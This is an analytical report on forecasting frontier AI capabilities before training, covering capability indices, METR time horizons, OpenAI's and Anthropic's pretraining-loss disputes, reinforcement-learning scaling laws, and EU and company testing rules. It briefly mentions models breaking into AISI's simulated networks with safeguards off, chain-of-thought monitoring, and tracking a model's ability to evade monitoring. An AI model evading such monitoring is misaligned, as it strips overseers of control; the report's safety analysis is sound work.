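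The published scores aren't enough to tell whether Mythos Preview was a single jump or part of a lasting change in the trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that a single jump could explain the results of Anthropic's public models alone, but argues that its unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's chart and found that a jump combined with a slope about 1.6 times the old one also fits well. dprkay adds that the error bars are large enough for the pattern to be partly noise.

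If Anthropic has caught up on reinforcement learning, its models' scores should follow a new straight line, rising by around 29 points a year. If AI is speeding up the research, each model helps to build the next, and the line should keep getting steeper. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so Anthropic's leadership is better placed than outsiders to judge between these explanations.

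### From the AECI to a time horizon

An index measures general ability, so a forecaster still has to convert it into a result on a particular test. The consultant's post tried this with METR's time horizon. It fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon:

log(horizon) = c + d × AECI

For the horizon at 50% success, the line explained more than 99% of the variation among the models in the fit. It predicted a horizon of 40.3 hours at 50% success and 5.5 hours at 80% for Mythos Preview. METR then measured more than 16 hours at 50% and 3 hours 6 minutes at 80%. The 50% measurement is a weak test of the forecast because very few of METR's tasks were longer than 16 hours. The 80% forecast was 77% too high, despite the close fit to older models.

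Part of this error may come from comparing different versions of the model. METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview from February or March, while the AECI score belonged to the stronger version that Anthropic announced in April. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, a later post by the same consultant, notes that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a substantial gap between the two versions on some cyber tests. METR hadn't published a result for the April version, so nobody could check the forecast properly.

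The same post shows how much the forecast depends on which benchmarks go into the index. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic recalculated the AECI from 11 evaluations instead of 25, which slightly shifted the scores of older models. The forecast for Mythos Preview fell from 40.3 to 33.8 hours at 50% success and from 5.5 to 4.6 hours at 80%.

All these forecasts use the finished model's AECI score. Before training, a company would have had to predict that score, and the old line's prediction was 5.8 points too low. In the first set of forecasts, the 4.5 points between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview more than doubled the horizon, so a score 5.8 points too low divides the horizon by about 2.7. A forecast made before the training run would have been about 2 hours at 80% success. That is a third below METR's measurement, while the forecast from the finished model's score was well above it. The errors in the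 two steps happened to partly offset each other, which a company can't count on.

### A network that GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into

Mythos Preview's lead was larger in cybersecurity than in general ability. Epoch AI built an index from cyber tests alone and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. An index for one field should give better warning about that field. But it still averages over many tests, and a threshold may depend on a single hard test.

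AISI builds simulated company networks for models to attack. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, which represents a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder networks, including Zero Energy, with stronger security and no route that the designers had left open on purpose. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while the two newer OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, and GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12.

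The models ran with their cyber safeguards off and no security team watching. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The result therefore doesn't show that a member of the public could use the released model to break into a real company. But it is relevant to OpenAI's highest cyber risk level. OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 below that level partly because the model couldn't complete an attack on a hardened target by itself.

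*OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected the network to hold out "for a lot longer." The ECI would have been little help in forecasting the result. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161 in July, within 2 points of the highest score on Epoch AI's list, and still failed every time. As long as every model fails a test, item response theory can give only a minimum for its difficulty. A forecaster who predicted GPT-6 Astra's ECI score exactly could not have converted it into a success rate on Zero Energy.

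The speed of the change also suggests that this test is unusually steep. At 14 points a year, the frontier gains less than 6 ECI points between July and December. If the true success rate rose from 5% to 95% over those 6 points, the steepness a would be about 1, five times the value in the invented example above. (If GPT-6 Astra jumped well above the trend, a could be lower.) On a test that steep, the success rate rises from 5% to 50% over about 3 points, which takes about 11 weeks at the ECI's recent pace.

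## Pretraining loss and reinforcement learning: the figures OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026

A company can calculate a model's capability index only once the model is finished, but it can forecast pretraining loss from small runs. If it could also predict from that loss which dangerous capabilities the model would have, most of the forecasting problem would be solved. Outsiders had little chance to check whether such predictions work on frontier models until late 2026, because the leading companies rarely shared their loss figures.

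On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's figures, although they give competitors a clearer view of the company's progress. He argued that developers should use loss to compare models and set shared safety standards. Less than two weeks later, Kaplan replied by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and giving his reasons for not relying on loss alone.

### Thirteen models tested on OpenAI's own code

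OpenAI's series covers 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5. The company measured each base model's loss on the same set of code from its internal codebase.

The test text has to be absent from the training data, because a model can predict a passage well if it has memorized it. That is hard to guarantee for text on the public internet, but OpenAI knows that its internal code isn't there. Staff joke that a model is its loss on that code, and *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on a discussion with the team behind that model, quotes a team member who calls the codebase the company's best test set.

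KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, lists the main loss values and the abilities Pachocki associates with them. The third column below converts each loss into the typical (geometric mean) probability the model gave to the correct next token.

| Model | Loss | Probability of the correct token | Abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | fluent conversation |
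| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | useful step-by-step reasoning, the starting point for reasoning models |
| Recent models | below 0.80 | above 45% | large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | 47% | breakthrough results on open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% | "transformative", but not specified |

Pachocki bases the last row on recent progress. He doesn't know what the new capabilities will be, and says developers may not be testing for them yet. This is a very incomplete forecast of dangerous capabilities. A company that expected its next model to reach 0.69 would have reason to test more broadly and tighten security, but it couldn't tell whether to prepare for a cyber threshold, a biology threshold or neither.

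The earlier rows don't help much either, because Pachocki matched abilities to losses after seeing both. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky objects in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

OpenAI's experience in mathematics also suggests that the warning could be short. KIberblick reports that soon after staff switched to the model at about 0.76, solutions to long-open problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in AI research as early as 2027.

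### The proposal for common limits

Pachocki proposes "common limits" on development, based on loss and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross the first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior, and would then agree on the next limit. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a developer checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the full proposal, which also calls for shared norms for evaluating such models by the time anyone first uses them.

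OpenAI's chief scientist prefers loss to benchmarks because benchmarks become obsolete as models max them out, while OpenAI has used the same measure of loss for years. He also argues that surprising new capabilities mainly come from better prediction of text, no matter how much of the development work AI does. As Stanciuc (2026) points out in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, the chief scientist doesn't say where the first limit should be or when it should take effect.

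A company that can forecast loss accurately can tell before training whether a planned model would cross a limit on loss, which is a large advantage when deciding whether to start a run. Marin forecast the loss of one of its models to within 0.2%. At a loss of 0.70, an error of that size would be 0.0014, which is small even compared with the width of Pachocki's 0.68–0.70 window. None of the methods for forecasting cyber or biology results comes close to that accuracy.

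Crossing the limit may reveal little about a model's abilities. Zach Stein-Perlman, in a comment below Davidmanheim's post, argues that a developer could easily make the loss worse while hardly reducing the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim thinks pretraining loss is harder to manipulate than most measures, but that a developer could still deliberately sabotage it on a known test set. Both object that a limit on pretraining would leave post-training unrestricted.

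### One year on the old slope

Cotra and Denain, with their METR colleague Cunningham, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's pretraining losses against release date. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes the newest point, an unreleased internal model.

A forecaster who extended the old line by a year in February 2026 would have predicted a fall in loss of 0.022. At the new pace the loss falls by 0.156, so the predicted loss is 0.134 too high, and the model predicts text better than expected. At the old pace, the loss would take another 6.1 years to fall that far. The error is also more than one and a half times the whole improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

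The size of the speed-up depends on how METR fits the trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives a range of about four to ten times. In the table, the old slope stays at 0.022 and the new one varies.

| New pace compared with the old | Fall in one year | Error of the old forecast | Extra years the old line would need |
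|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 0.088 | 0.066 | 3 |
| 7.1 times | 0.156 | 0.134 | 6.1 |
| 10 times | 0.220 | 0.198 | 9 |

These are projections, because the year after the break doesn't end until February 2027. The central estimate already implies an error of about 0.11 by early December 2026, about ten months after the break.

The forecast date for Pachocki's window also depends on which slope is used. Starting from 0.76, models would reach 0.70 in under five months and 0.68 in about six months on the new slope, but would take 2.7 and 3.6 years on the old one. A company that scheduled its safeguards using the old slope could be about three years late.

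But the new slope may be just as unreliable. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user called gw offers an ordinary explanation for the break. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then in about March 2026 finished a model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming together. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of improvements at once, and used computing capacity it had previously been unable to use. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders usually think the largest runs take three or four months, so there was time for at least one more increase in scale.

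If gw is right, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog, and anyone who extends the new slope will overestimate how strong later models will be. If AI itself has sped up the research, the new pace could continue or increase. Thirteen losses plotted against dates aren't enough to show which explanation is correct.

OpenAI's leaders could foresee the change better than outsiders could, because they knew the next run would use more compute and better methods, and they could fit a loss law to small runs with the new recipe. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. That would help show whether the 2026 models departed from the old scaling curve or OpenAI simply moved along it faster.

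### Tokenizers, a small test set and an unknown floor

Part of the apparent acceleration may come from a change in OpenAI's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Loss is an average per token, so it depends on how the text is split. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published losses may not correct for this.

Suppose the old tokenizer splits a file into 1,000 tokens and the new one, which has a larger vocabulary, splits it into 950. If a model's total loss on the file is 860 with either tokenizer, its loss per token is 0.86 with the old one and 0.905 with the new one, even though it predicts the file equally well. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and GPT-4o about 0.904, so an uncorrected difference of this size would have hidden most of the improvement between them.

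It would also have made the trend before 2026 look too flat. Adding back 0.045 over the 3.2 years before the break raises the old slope from 0.022 to roughly 0.036 a year. The speed-up would then be about fourfold instead of sevenfold, which is still large. The actual difference in token counts on OpenAI's code may be bigger or smaller than in this example.

Loss per token is also hard to compare between companies. Anthropic's models use more tokens per word, which lowers their loss per token, so Davidmanheim warns that a common limit that ignores this would make them look closer to the limit than equally good OpenAI models. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this isn't hard. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens removes the distortion, but only if the companies also use the same test text. Each company currently tests on its own code, so outsiders can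 compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels.

OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact, which Mowshowitz doubts but doesn't rule out. Code is also a narrow test, because a developer that adds more code to the training data may lower the loss without improving the model's knowledge of virology. A fall from 0.80 to 0.76 on OpenAI's code is therefore weaker evidence about biology than about hacking.

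Pachocki himself raises the problem of the floor, the lowest loss that any model could reach. Nobody knows where it is, and close to it a small improvement in loss could be a very large step. In the invented loss law from the first section, ten times the compute closes a fifth of the gap above the floor. Under that law, going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take 2.7 times the effective compute if the floor were zero, about 25 times if it were 0.50, and about 380 times if it were 0.60. Pachocki picks the next window by extrapolating in equal steps of loss, which assumes that the last few hundredths are worth about as much as the earlier ones.

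### Equal losses, different abilities

Kaplan's main objection to a limit based on loss is that it does not account for reinforcement learning, though he finds loss useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining. He cites pairs of models that had similar losses but very different AECI scores. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary of his article, gives the figures.

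| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three | 140 |

The losses in the first four rows were measured on OpenAI's code, so they can't be compared with those of the Claude models. The reasoning models o1 and o3 had almost the same losses as GPT-4o, but their AECI scores were 15.5 and 22 points higher. The losses are probably so close because OpenAI built o1 and o3 on the same base model as GPT-4o or a very similar one. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower.

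Pretraining loss would have badly underpredicted o3's AECI. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, neither of which is a reasoning model, the loss fell by 0.028 and the AECI rose by 10 points, or about 3.6 points per 0.01 of loss. o3's loss differed from GPT-4o's by only 0.002, so a forecaster who knew it exactly and applied that rate would have expected a gain of 0.7 points. The actual gain was 22 points, so the forecast would have been 21 points too low, which is about 19 months of progress at the 13.6 points a year that Anthropic's models had been gaining. Two models are too few to estimate the rate reliably, but no plausible rate would predict a 22-point gain from so small a difference in loss.

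The same error is smaller for the Claude models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out eight months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scored 10 points higher with nearly the same loss. A forecast based on release date, at 13.6 points a year, would have given a gain of about 9 points, so the date was a much better predictor than the loss. This comparison makes the date look a little better than it was, because Anthropic calculated that slope later, when it already knew how its models had developed.

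OpenAI's full series supports the same conclusion. Mowshowitz observes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and infers that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from post-training and reasoning. A company that used loss to predict dangerous capabilities would have expected them to change very little over those years.

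### Faster loss without a matching jump in capability

The rate of 3.6 points per 0.01 is also wrong for the models of 2026, but this time it predicts too large a gain. At that rate, a fall in loss of 0.156 in a year implies a gain of about 56 points, whereas the best public models have been gaining about 14 points a year on the ECI, which has a similar scale. According to Techkoll, neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break in trend that matches the one in OpenAI's loss.

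In a research note of 5 December 2026, three METR researchers suggest an explanation. They think models differ both in how well they predict each token and in how well they use many tokens to solve a problem. A model can improve on benchmarks by getting better at long reasoning while its base model's loss barely changes, as happened with o1 and o3. OpenAI's models have differed over time in the balance between these two abilities, and both capability indices let models use output tokens flexibly. METR presents this as a hypothesis and reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports.

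If the hypothesis is right, a forecaster needs at least two inputs, one for the base model and one for how well it will reason at length. Loss provides only the first. The errors in 2024 and 2026 had opposite signs because OpenAI first made most of its progress in long reasoning and then started improving the base model again.

Anthropic's curve is only a limited test of this. METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. nostalgebraist explains Anthropic's faster AECI growth since late 2025 by the late arrival of large-scale reinforcement learning. That explanation would fit a jump in capability with little change in loss. A simultaneous fall in loss suggests that something besides reinforcement learning also improved.

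### Kaplan's other objections

oaoage lists two more drawbacks in Kaplan's article. A company can change its loss through the way it arranges training or formats the test, without a corresponding change in what the model can do. This matters for forecasting even if nobody cheats. Once a limit depends on a number, companies have a reason to choose recipes that keep the number high, and the old relationship between loss and ability may no longer hold for those recipes.

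In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) also expects a limit on pretraining to push developers towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous because it has alignment problems of its own. He adds that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train, which would let them make a larger jump when the limit was lifted. In the worst case, the loss would stay at the agreed level while cyber and AI research abilities kept rising.

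Pachocki already acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning can raise a model's abilities dramatically without lowering its loss, and his proposal includes "other measurements". The two scientists therefore disagree less about the facts than about how central loss should be. Kaplan wants companies to track several measures, including general capability, a model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He says Anthropic will share data with OpenAI and others.

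For forecasting before training, though, Kaplan's preferred measures come too late, unless the company can also forecast what reinforcement learning will contribute.

### A scaling law for reinforcement learning

Researchers have started to look for such a forecast. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip) on reinforcement learning runs, mostly on mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. They measured the pass rate on problems they had kept out of training and fitted it with an S-shaped curve:

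R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and R(C) is the pass rate after spending it. R0 is the pass rate at the start, and A is the pass rate the run would approach with unlimited compute. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. A power law like the one for loss would fit less well, because a pass rate can't go above 100% and often levels off well before that.

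Under this formula, a recipe can improve by raising the ceiling A, or by reaching the same ceiling with less compute through a lower Cmid or a higher B. Khatri and colleagues found that many common design choices mainly affect how fast a run improves, while a few change the ceiling. For example, calculating the model's final layer with higher numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. They also found that a recipe that looks better in a short run can end up worse in a long one.

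Their largest test was a single run of 100,000 GPU-hours on a model with 8 billion parameters. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours, and the second half followed the forecast closely. For a larger model, they fitted the curve to the first 16,000 hours and extrapolated to 45,000, again with good results. When they repeated a run three times, the estimated ceiling varied by about 2 percentage points, so smaller differences may be noise.

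This is an advance because it shows that the gain from reinforcement learning can follow a regular curve. But the extrapolations cover a factor of two or three, compared with a thousand or more for the best loss forecasts. An invented example shows why extrapolating much further is hard. Two runs start at a pass rate of 10%, with B equal to 1. The first has a ceiling of 40% and reaches its midpoint at 3,000 GPU-hours, while the second has a ceiling of 70% and reaches its midpoint at 6,000.

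| GPU-hours | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| 300 | 12.7% | 12.9% |
| 1,000 | 17.5% | 18.6% |
| 3,000 | 25.0% | 30.0% |
| 10,000 | 33.1% | 47.5% |
| 30,000 | 37.3% | 60.0% |

After 300 hours, the two runs' pass rates differ by about 0.1 points, far less than the noise in a real test, but after 30,000 hours they differ by almost 23 points. Early in a run, the pass rate depends almost entirely on the ratio of the possible gain to the midpoint, which is the same in both runs. The ceiling can be estimated only once the curve starts to bend. A forecaster using only the first few hundred hours could easily predict that a model will stay below a threshold it later exceeds by a wide margin.

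### What the curve leaves out before training

The fits by Khatri and colleagues also start from a finished base model, so the forecast comes after the company has used the pretraining compute. To forecast earlier, the company would have to run reinforcement learning on several small base models of increasing size, estimate a ceiling for each, and extrapolate the ceilings to the planned model. The larger of the two models in their experiments had a higher ceiling and passed the smaller one's final result with about a sixth of the compute. But two models of different designs aren't enough to fit a law for how the ceiling changes with size or loss.

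Small models may also give no signal, because reinforcement learning has nothing to strengthen in a model that never succeeds. Without partial credit or hints, such a model's score will stay at zero, even if a larger model would improve quickly.

These experiments measure the pass rate on problems similar to the ones the model trained on. That makes them reasonably useful to a company that trains on capture-the-flag exercises and wants to forecast results on new ones. They are much less useful for forecasting abilities that improve as a side effect of other training, such as hands-on laboratory skills, which developers can hardly train with an automatic check. Even a correct forecast for mathematics might not apply to unusual machine-learning tasks such as WeirdML, where Epoch AI found no acceleration.

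It is also unclear how much of the gain in Kaplan's pairs came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI notes that within the same few months, developers used more reinforcement learning, models began to write out long reasoning, and users gave them more computation to answer each question. Reinforcement learning made the longer reasoning useful, but part of the higher score depends on how many tokens the evaluator allows. A 2024 forecast of o3's score would have needed assumptions about both training and the token limit.

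The method is better suited to a later decision, made during the reinforcement learning stage, because the sigmoid can forecast the pass rate partway through. With a fit like the one for the larger model, a company could see roughly where the pass rate was heading while almost two thirds of the compute was still unused. It could then stop the run or prepare its safeguards before the model reached that rate.

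## What rules ask for, and how accurate a forecast must be to change a decision

So far, a company that has forecast a planned model's score decides what to do about it largely under its own rules. EU law requires the company to tell regulators that a very large model is coming. Under a code of practice linked to that law, the company is also asked to estimate when it will reach a higher level of risk. Neither requires it to predict the model's score on a cyber, biology or AI-research test before training starts.

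### Compute notices and risk dates in the EU

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model exceeding that threshold, or of learning that it will. This requires a forecast of compute, which is easy to make from the training plan. For example, the 6ND rule (6 × parameters × training tokens) gives 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP for a model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, so the company knows it will have to give notice.

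The notice reveals little about what the model will be able to do, because models trained with about the same compute, such as BLOOM and Qwen1.5-14B, can differ widely in ability.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice goes further. It is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. According to the policy research center CSET, the Code's safety chapter mainly implements four duties in the Act: evaluating models, assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, and keeping the models secure. The Code also requires companies to set measurable risk thresholds and explain how these guide their decisions, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025).

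For risk tiers based on those thresholds, the company must estimate when it will first have a model above the highest tier it has already reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution and can draw on surveys shared with other developers, but the company must state its assumptions. Of these rules, this one comes closest to requiring a forecast of dangerous capabilities.

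The requirement is still weak. The estimate is for the company's future models, so it need not cover a particular run. The Code also sets no standard of accuracy. A range as wide as Pimpale and colleagues' interval of almost eight years for RE-Bench would probably be acceptable if the company justified it. A company has to publish only a summary of its framework, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risk, so outsiders may never see the estimate or be able to score it.

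### Retesting after every fourfold rise in compute

Anthropic tried to reduce the need for forecasts in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023. The company would test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during a training run, and at least every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

Tests run at intervals can come too late, so Anthropic added a safety margin. It aimed for the tests to trigger a warning at a level of ability that takes about one-sixth as much effective compute to reach as the level it was worried about.

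Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 60 units of effective compute. The company then sets the alarm to go off at 10. In the worst case, a model passes a test just below 10 units and has its next test just below 40. That test sets off the alarm, and the company can still increase effective compute by half before reaching 60. Without the margin between 10 and 60, a model could pass a test just below 60 and reach almost 240 before its next test.

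The scheme assumes that no ability goes from harmless to dangerous within a sixfold increase, and uses this assumption in place of a forecast of the score. But OpenAI's results on AISI's Zero Energy network suggest that scores on some tests rise very steeply.

Effective compute was also hard to measure. The policy suggested tracking it through measures such as loss on a test set, but pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4o and the much stronger o3. A company that relied on that loss would have seen no reason to retest until the three-month deadline.

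Anthropic replaced this rule in October 2024. The new version required full testing after either a fourfold rise in effective compute, judged by automated tests in the risky fields, or six months of accumulated progress in fine-tuning and elicitation. It also required staff to forecast informally whether test results would improve before the next full round. These forecasts were short-range and did not have to include numbers. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy again, basing it on risk reports that it publishes every three to six months.

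### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The other two companies have moved in a similar direction. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, planned tests at every doubling of effective compute and promised research on scaling trends because measures such as stronger security take time. The April 2025 version sets no compute interval for testing. It requires safeguards before release for models at the "High" level, and also during development for models at the "Critical" level.

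In 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Its September 2025 framework instead calls for regular tests against alert thresholds, set low enough to give warning before a model reaches a critical level.

| Text | Main requirement | Type |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | notice once a company knows that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP | forecast of compute |
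| EU Code of Practice | estimated date of reaching a higher risk tier; lighter tests at set points | forecast of a date, tests at intervals |
| Anthropic, 2023 | tests after each fourfold rise in effective compute and every three months | tests at intervals |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | tests after a fourfold rise or six months of other progress | tests at intervals, informal forecast |
| Anthropic, 2026 | risk reports every three to six months | assessment at intervals |
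| OpenAI, April 2025 | safeguards before release, or during development at the highest level | mainly tests before release |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | regular tests against alert thresholds | tests at intervals |

All three companies have therefore replaced fixed compute intervals with more judgement about when to test, and that judgement involves some forecasting. The Frontier Model Forum lists planned increases in model size as one factor in when to test, and says developers need ways to identify which training runs deserve more extensive testing. A company that tests a run more often because the model is much larger is making a rough forecast, even without a numerical estimate.

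None of the three appears to have published a forecast of a model's dangerous-capability score before the model's training run. OpenAI published its coding forecast for GPT-4 only with the finished model, though it planned to register later forecasts before training. Marin has preregistered forecasts, but of loss rather than dangerous capabilities.

### A threshold of 50% and a forecast of 40%

Suppose a company has set its threshold at 50% on a hacking test and forecasts that its planned model will score 40%. Whether it should prepare for a model above the threshold depends on how far off such forecasts usually are.

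If the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the chance of reaching the threshold is

chance = 1 − Φ((T − F − b)/s)

T is the threshold and F is the forecast. Past forecasts were too low by b on average, and their errors typically differed from that average by s. Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value.

If forecasts are unbiased and the typical error is 8 points, a threshold 10 points above the forecast is 1.25 typical errors away, and the score has about an 11% chance of reaching it. With a typical error of 16 points, the chance is about 27%. Pimpale and colleagues had a typical error of roughly 8 points in their backtest and 16 points later, against real results. If forecasts run 10 points too low on average, the best estimate of the score is 50%, which is the threshold, so the chance is 50% however large the other errors are.

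These cases can have the same RMSE, because its square is b² + s². An RMSE of 16 points could come from unbiased forecasts, which gives a 27% risk, or from forecasts that are 10 points too low on average with a spread of 12.5 points, which gives a 50% risk. A company that records only the size of its past misses, and not their direction, could therefore misjudge the risk by almost a factor of two.

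If the company has scored only three earlier forecasts, its true typical error could be much larger than 16 points. The standard correction, Student's t-distribution, raises the chance of reaching the threshold only from 27% to 29% for a forecast of 40%, but from 3% to 8% for a forecast of 20%. The simple formula therefore understates the risk of a low forecast when the track record is short.

### False alarms and missed warnings

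A chance of 27% doesn't settle the matter until the company compares two costs. One is the cost of a false alarm, A, where the company prepares and the model turns out to be below the threshold. The other is the cost of a missed warning, M, where it doesn't prepare and the model crosses. If preparing in time would prevent the second cost, the company should prepare whenever

chance > A / (A + M)

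If a missed warning is five times as bad as a false alarm, the better choice is to prepare when the chance is above one in six, or about 17%. That means waiting at 11% and acting at 27%. The forecast in this example is 40% in both cases, so the decision depends entirely on the forecaster's track record.

The company can also run the calculation in reverse to find the lowest forecast at which it should prepare. The table shows the results for a threshold of 50%.

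| Cost of a missed warning, compared with a false alarm | Prepare if the chance exceeds | Typical error 8 points | Typical error 16 points | 16 points, and 10 too low on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 33% | forecast above 47% | above 43% | above 33% |
| 5 times | 17% | above 42% | above 35% | above 25% |
| 20 times | 5% | above 37% | above 23% | above 13% |

At a cost ratio of five, a forecast of 40% justifies waiting only if the typical error is below about 10 points. Even with a typical error of 8 points, an average underestimate of a little over 2 points is enough to reverse the decision. Few of the checked agent forecasts were that accurate. But if the company expects a model to score 10%, a crude forecast is enough, because waiting is then the right choice in every cell of the table.

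The harm from a false alarm depends on how the company responds. Security work and filters for dangerous requests are rarely wasted, because a later model will probably need them anyway. Delaying a training run unnecessarily is a greater loss. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

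A company could therefore apply different cut-offs to the same forecast for different decisions. At a 27% chance, it might start work on safeguards, where a missed warning is perhaps five times as bad as a false alarm. It might still start the training run on time if it judges that, for a delay, a missed warning is only twice as bad, which puts the cut-off at 33%.

I think the harm from a missed warning is easy to overstate, because the company will normally test the finished model and can hold it back.

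Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. A company in this position has paid for a finished model it can't sell, which is expensive but not catastrophic.

Withholding a model from release doesn't protect it from theft, and staff may already be using it. Security has to be ready as soon as the weights (the model's trained parameters) are worth stealing, while filters for public users aren't needed until release. A forecast made before training is therefore more useful for security and internal use than for release safeguards.

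Companies have also acted without being sure that a model had crossed a threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against biological and chemical misuse because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them.

### How many months a forecast error costs

A company can convert an error in points into an error in time if it knows how fast scores are rising. The best Cybench score rose by 47 points in 2025, or about 4 points a month. At that pace, a forecast that is 8 points too low is about two months behind the actual score, and one 16 points too low is about four months behind.

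Suppose new safeguards take six months to build, and the company starts building them six months before it expects a model to cross the threshold. If its forecast is 16 points too low, a model crosses the threshold after two months, and the safeguards are ready four months too late. To allow for an error of that size, the company would have to start ten months before the forecast date.

Such a project may be too late even if it starts when pretraining does. If pretraining takes three or four months, safeguards that take six months to build will be ready in time only if post-training and testing take another two or three months. Anthropic's six-week delay would cover much of that remaining time.

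Amodei said the main reasons for the delay were to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment, and that no incident had prompted it. He didn't cite a forecast of the next model's scores. The company could base its decision on the progress of its protections, which it can measure directly.

### If a government could block a training run

In June 2026 Amodei argued that governments should be able to block or deter dangerous deployments (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). In November he extended this to training in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which outlines a law requiring companies to assess the risks of frontier models and undergo outside testing. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) adds that the assessment would be due every time a company begins training such a model.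 The government could use a defined administrative process, meant to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", to block releases, internal use and training that pose an unacceptable risk.

Amodei earlier considered limiting the compute that companies use for capabilities research. Parekh writes that Amodei now prefers capability thresholds, under which an agency would block any model that reaches a threshold without safety and security to match.

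An agency can apply a compute limit before a training run because the company knows how much compute it plans to use, but the agency can't test a model's abilities until the model exists. OpenAI's proposed common limits, based partly on pretraining loss, would be easier to apply in advance than limits that depend on such tests.

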